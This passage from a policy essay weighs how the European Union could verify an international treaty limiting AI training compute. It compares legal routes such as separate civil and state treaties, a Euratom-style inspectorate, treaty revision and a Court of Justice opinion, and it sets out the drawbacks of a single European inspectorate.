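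A treaty could lower its cap every year, as the Commission can lower its threshold. Each reduction would bring in more universities, hospitals and small companies, with more sites than any inspectorate could visit. The treaty could instead limit something other than operations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text in the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could stay within a limit on loss and still add dangerous skills afterwards.

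Inspectors would need different evidence for each measure. To check loss, they would need the model as saved after the first stage of training and a text that its developer had never used for training. The AI Office could probably request this under its existing powers if the model were on the European market. To check the share of computing that goes into research, inspectors would need a company's complete logs, including those for products it may never sell. The AI Act does not require companies to keep such logs.

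### Ways to close the gaps

**Separate treaties for civil and state computing.** The Union would conclude an agreement on commercial developers, and the member states would conclude their own on armies and intelligence services, as the Union already separates trade deals from investment deals. This needs no change to the EU treaties. The civil agreement could take effect within two years, while the states' agreement waited for national parliaments. Until the states' agreement took effect, a company that wanted to exceed the cap could lease its chips to a defence ministry. The civil agreement should therefore require operators to report when they move chips to military use, even if they disclose nothing else. Canada or Japan could also make its restraint conditional on ratification by France and Germany, since a states' agreement ratified only by Luxembourg and Malta would cover very few military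 chips.

**States acting for the Union.** If an AI inspection treaty were open only to states, the Council could authorise the members to join for the Union too, as it did for the Arms Trade Treaty. This would not require changing the EU treaties either. Each government would receive the inspectors itself, so the same officials could give them access to both commercial sites and air bases. But 27 parliaments would have to pass inspection laws, and many states have been slow even to appoint the authorities that the AI Act requires.

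A regulation could probably create an inspectorate like Euratom's, giving the Commission or a new agency a right to enter commercial data centres, on the same internal-market legal basis as most of the AI Act. A qualified majority in the Council and a majority in the Parliament could pass it. In 2014 the Court of Justice accepted that basis for the emergency powers of the EU's financial markets agency over traders, because the law had defined those powers closely. The AI Act took more than three years to pass, but its 2026 amendments took only about eight months.

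A regulation could not cover military computers. To create a compulsory right to inspect them, the member states would have to revise the EU treaties under Article 48 TEU, which requires a common agreement and 27 ratifications. The last large revision, the Lisbon Treaty, took two years to enter into force after signature, and Irish voters rejected it in a first referendum before approving it in a second. An easier route is an agreement outside the Union framework. In a 2012 case about the euro rescue fund, the Court accepted that governments may entrust tasks to the Commission under a treaty of their own, as long as the subject is not an exclusive Union competence and the tasks fit the Commission's role. A few willing states could use such a treaty to let Commission inspectors into their military data centres, while others, such as France, could decline.

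**An opinion from the Court.** The Court's advance opinions on planned agreements, under Article 218(11) TFEU, can also settle whether the Union has the power to conclude them. Governments and the main EU institutions can ask for an opinion on that question even before talks start, if the purpose of the agreement is clear. They cannot ask in the abstract, and in 2022 the Court refused to answer Belgium's question about a revised energy treaty because it had too little information about the future text. Recent opinions have taken about 20 to 27 months.

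A negative opinion can delay an agreement for years. In December 2014 the Court rejected the draft agreement for the Union to join the European Convention on Human Rights, and negotiators did not agree on a new version until 2023. A positive opinion would stop a government from contesting the division of powers later, but it would not give anyone access to a data centre. It would be worth the wait only if the talks were going to take as long anyway.

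| Option | Needs a change to the EU treaties? | Civil sites | Military sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate treaties | No | Covered through the Union, once EU law allows entry | Covered in states that ratify |
| States join for the Union | No | Covered through each state | Covered, with exceptions for secrets |
| Inspectorate under a regulation | No | Covered | Not covered |
| Inspectorate with rights over military sites | Yes, or a separate treaty among willing states | Covered | Covered where states have agreed |
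| Court opinion | No | No new access | No new access |

### The case against a single European inspectorate

Supporters of central inspection argue that without it, developers will train their models in whichever member state inspects least closely. This is a real danger because a training run is much easier to move than a uranium plant. But central inspection also has drawbacks, which the governments that would have to vote for it know well.

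Much of the information that would expose a secret training run is held by member states, whose police, tax offices, electricity regulators and intelligence services could each notice part of it. Intelligence services share information on the condition that the recipient does not pass it on, and few would send a tip to an office that reports to 27 governments. The Union has a satellite centre near Madrid that analyses images, including many that it buys or receives from governments, but it has no spies and no police officers with the power to arrest.

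A single inspectorate would also be a better target for hackers than any one company, because it could examine the source code of every European developer and perhaps copies of their models. Keeping fewer copies and giving fewer people access to them would be safer. It is also not obvious that all 27 member states need the same inspectors, since the Union's best-known developers are in only a few of them. Mistral is French, for example, and Black Forest Labs is German.

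Verification must also work for the EU's outside partner. If an international body insists on visiting sites itself, as the IAEA did with Euratom, a full European inspectorate may only duplicate its work. It would be cheaper for the AI Office to read logs and test models, which it can do from Brussels, and for national officials to provide access to sites. Swedish officials, for example, would let international inspectors into a site near Umeå, and the inspectors would choose what to examine.
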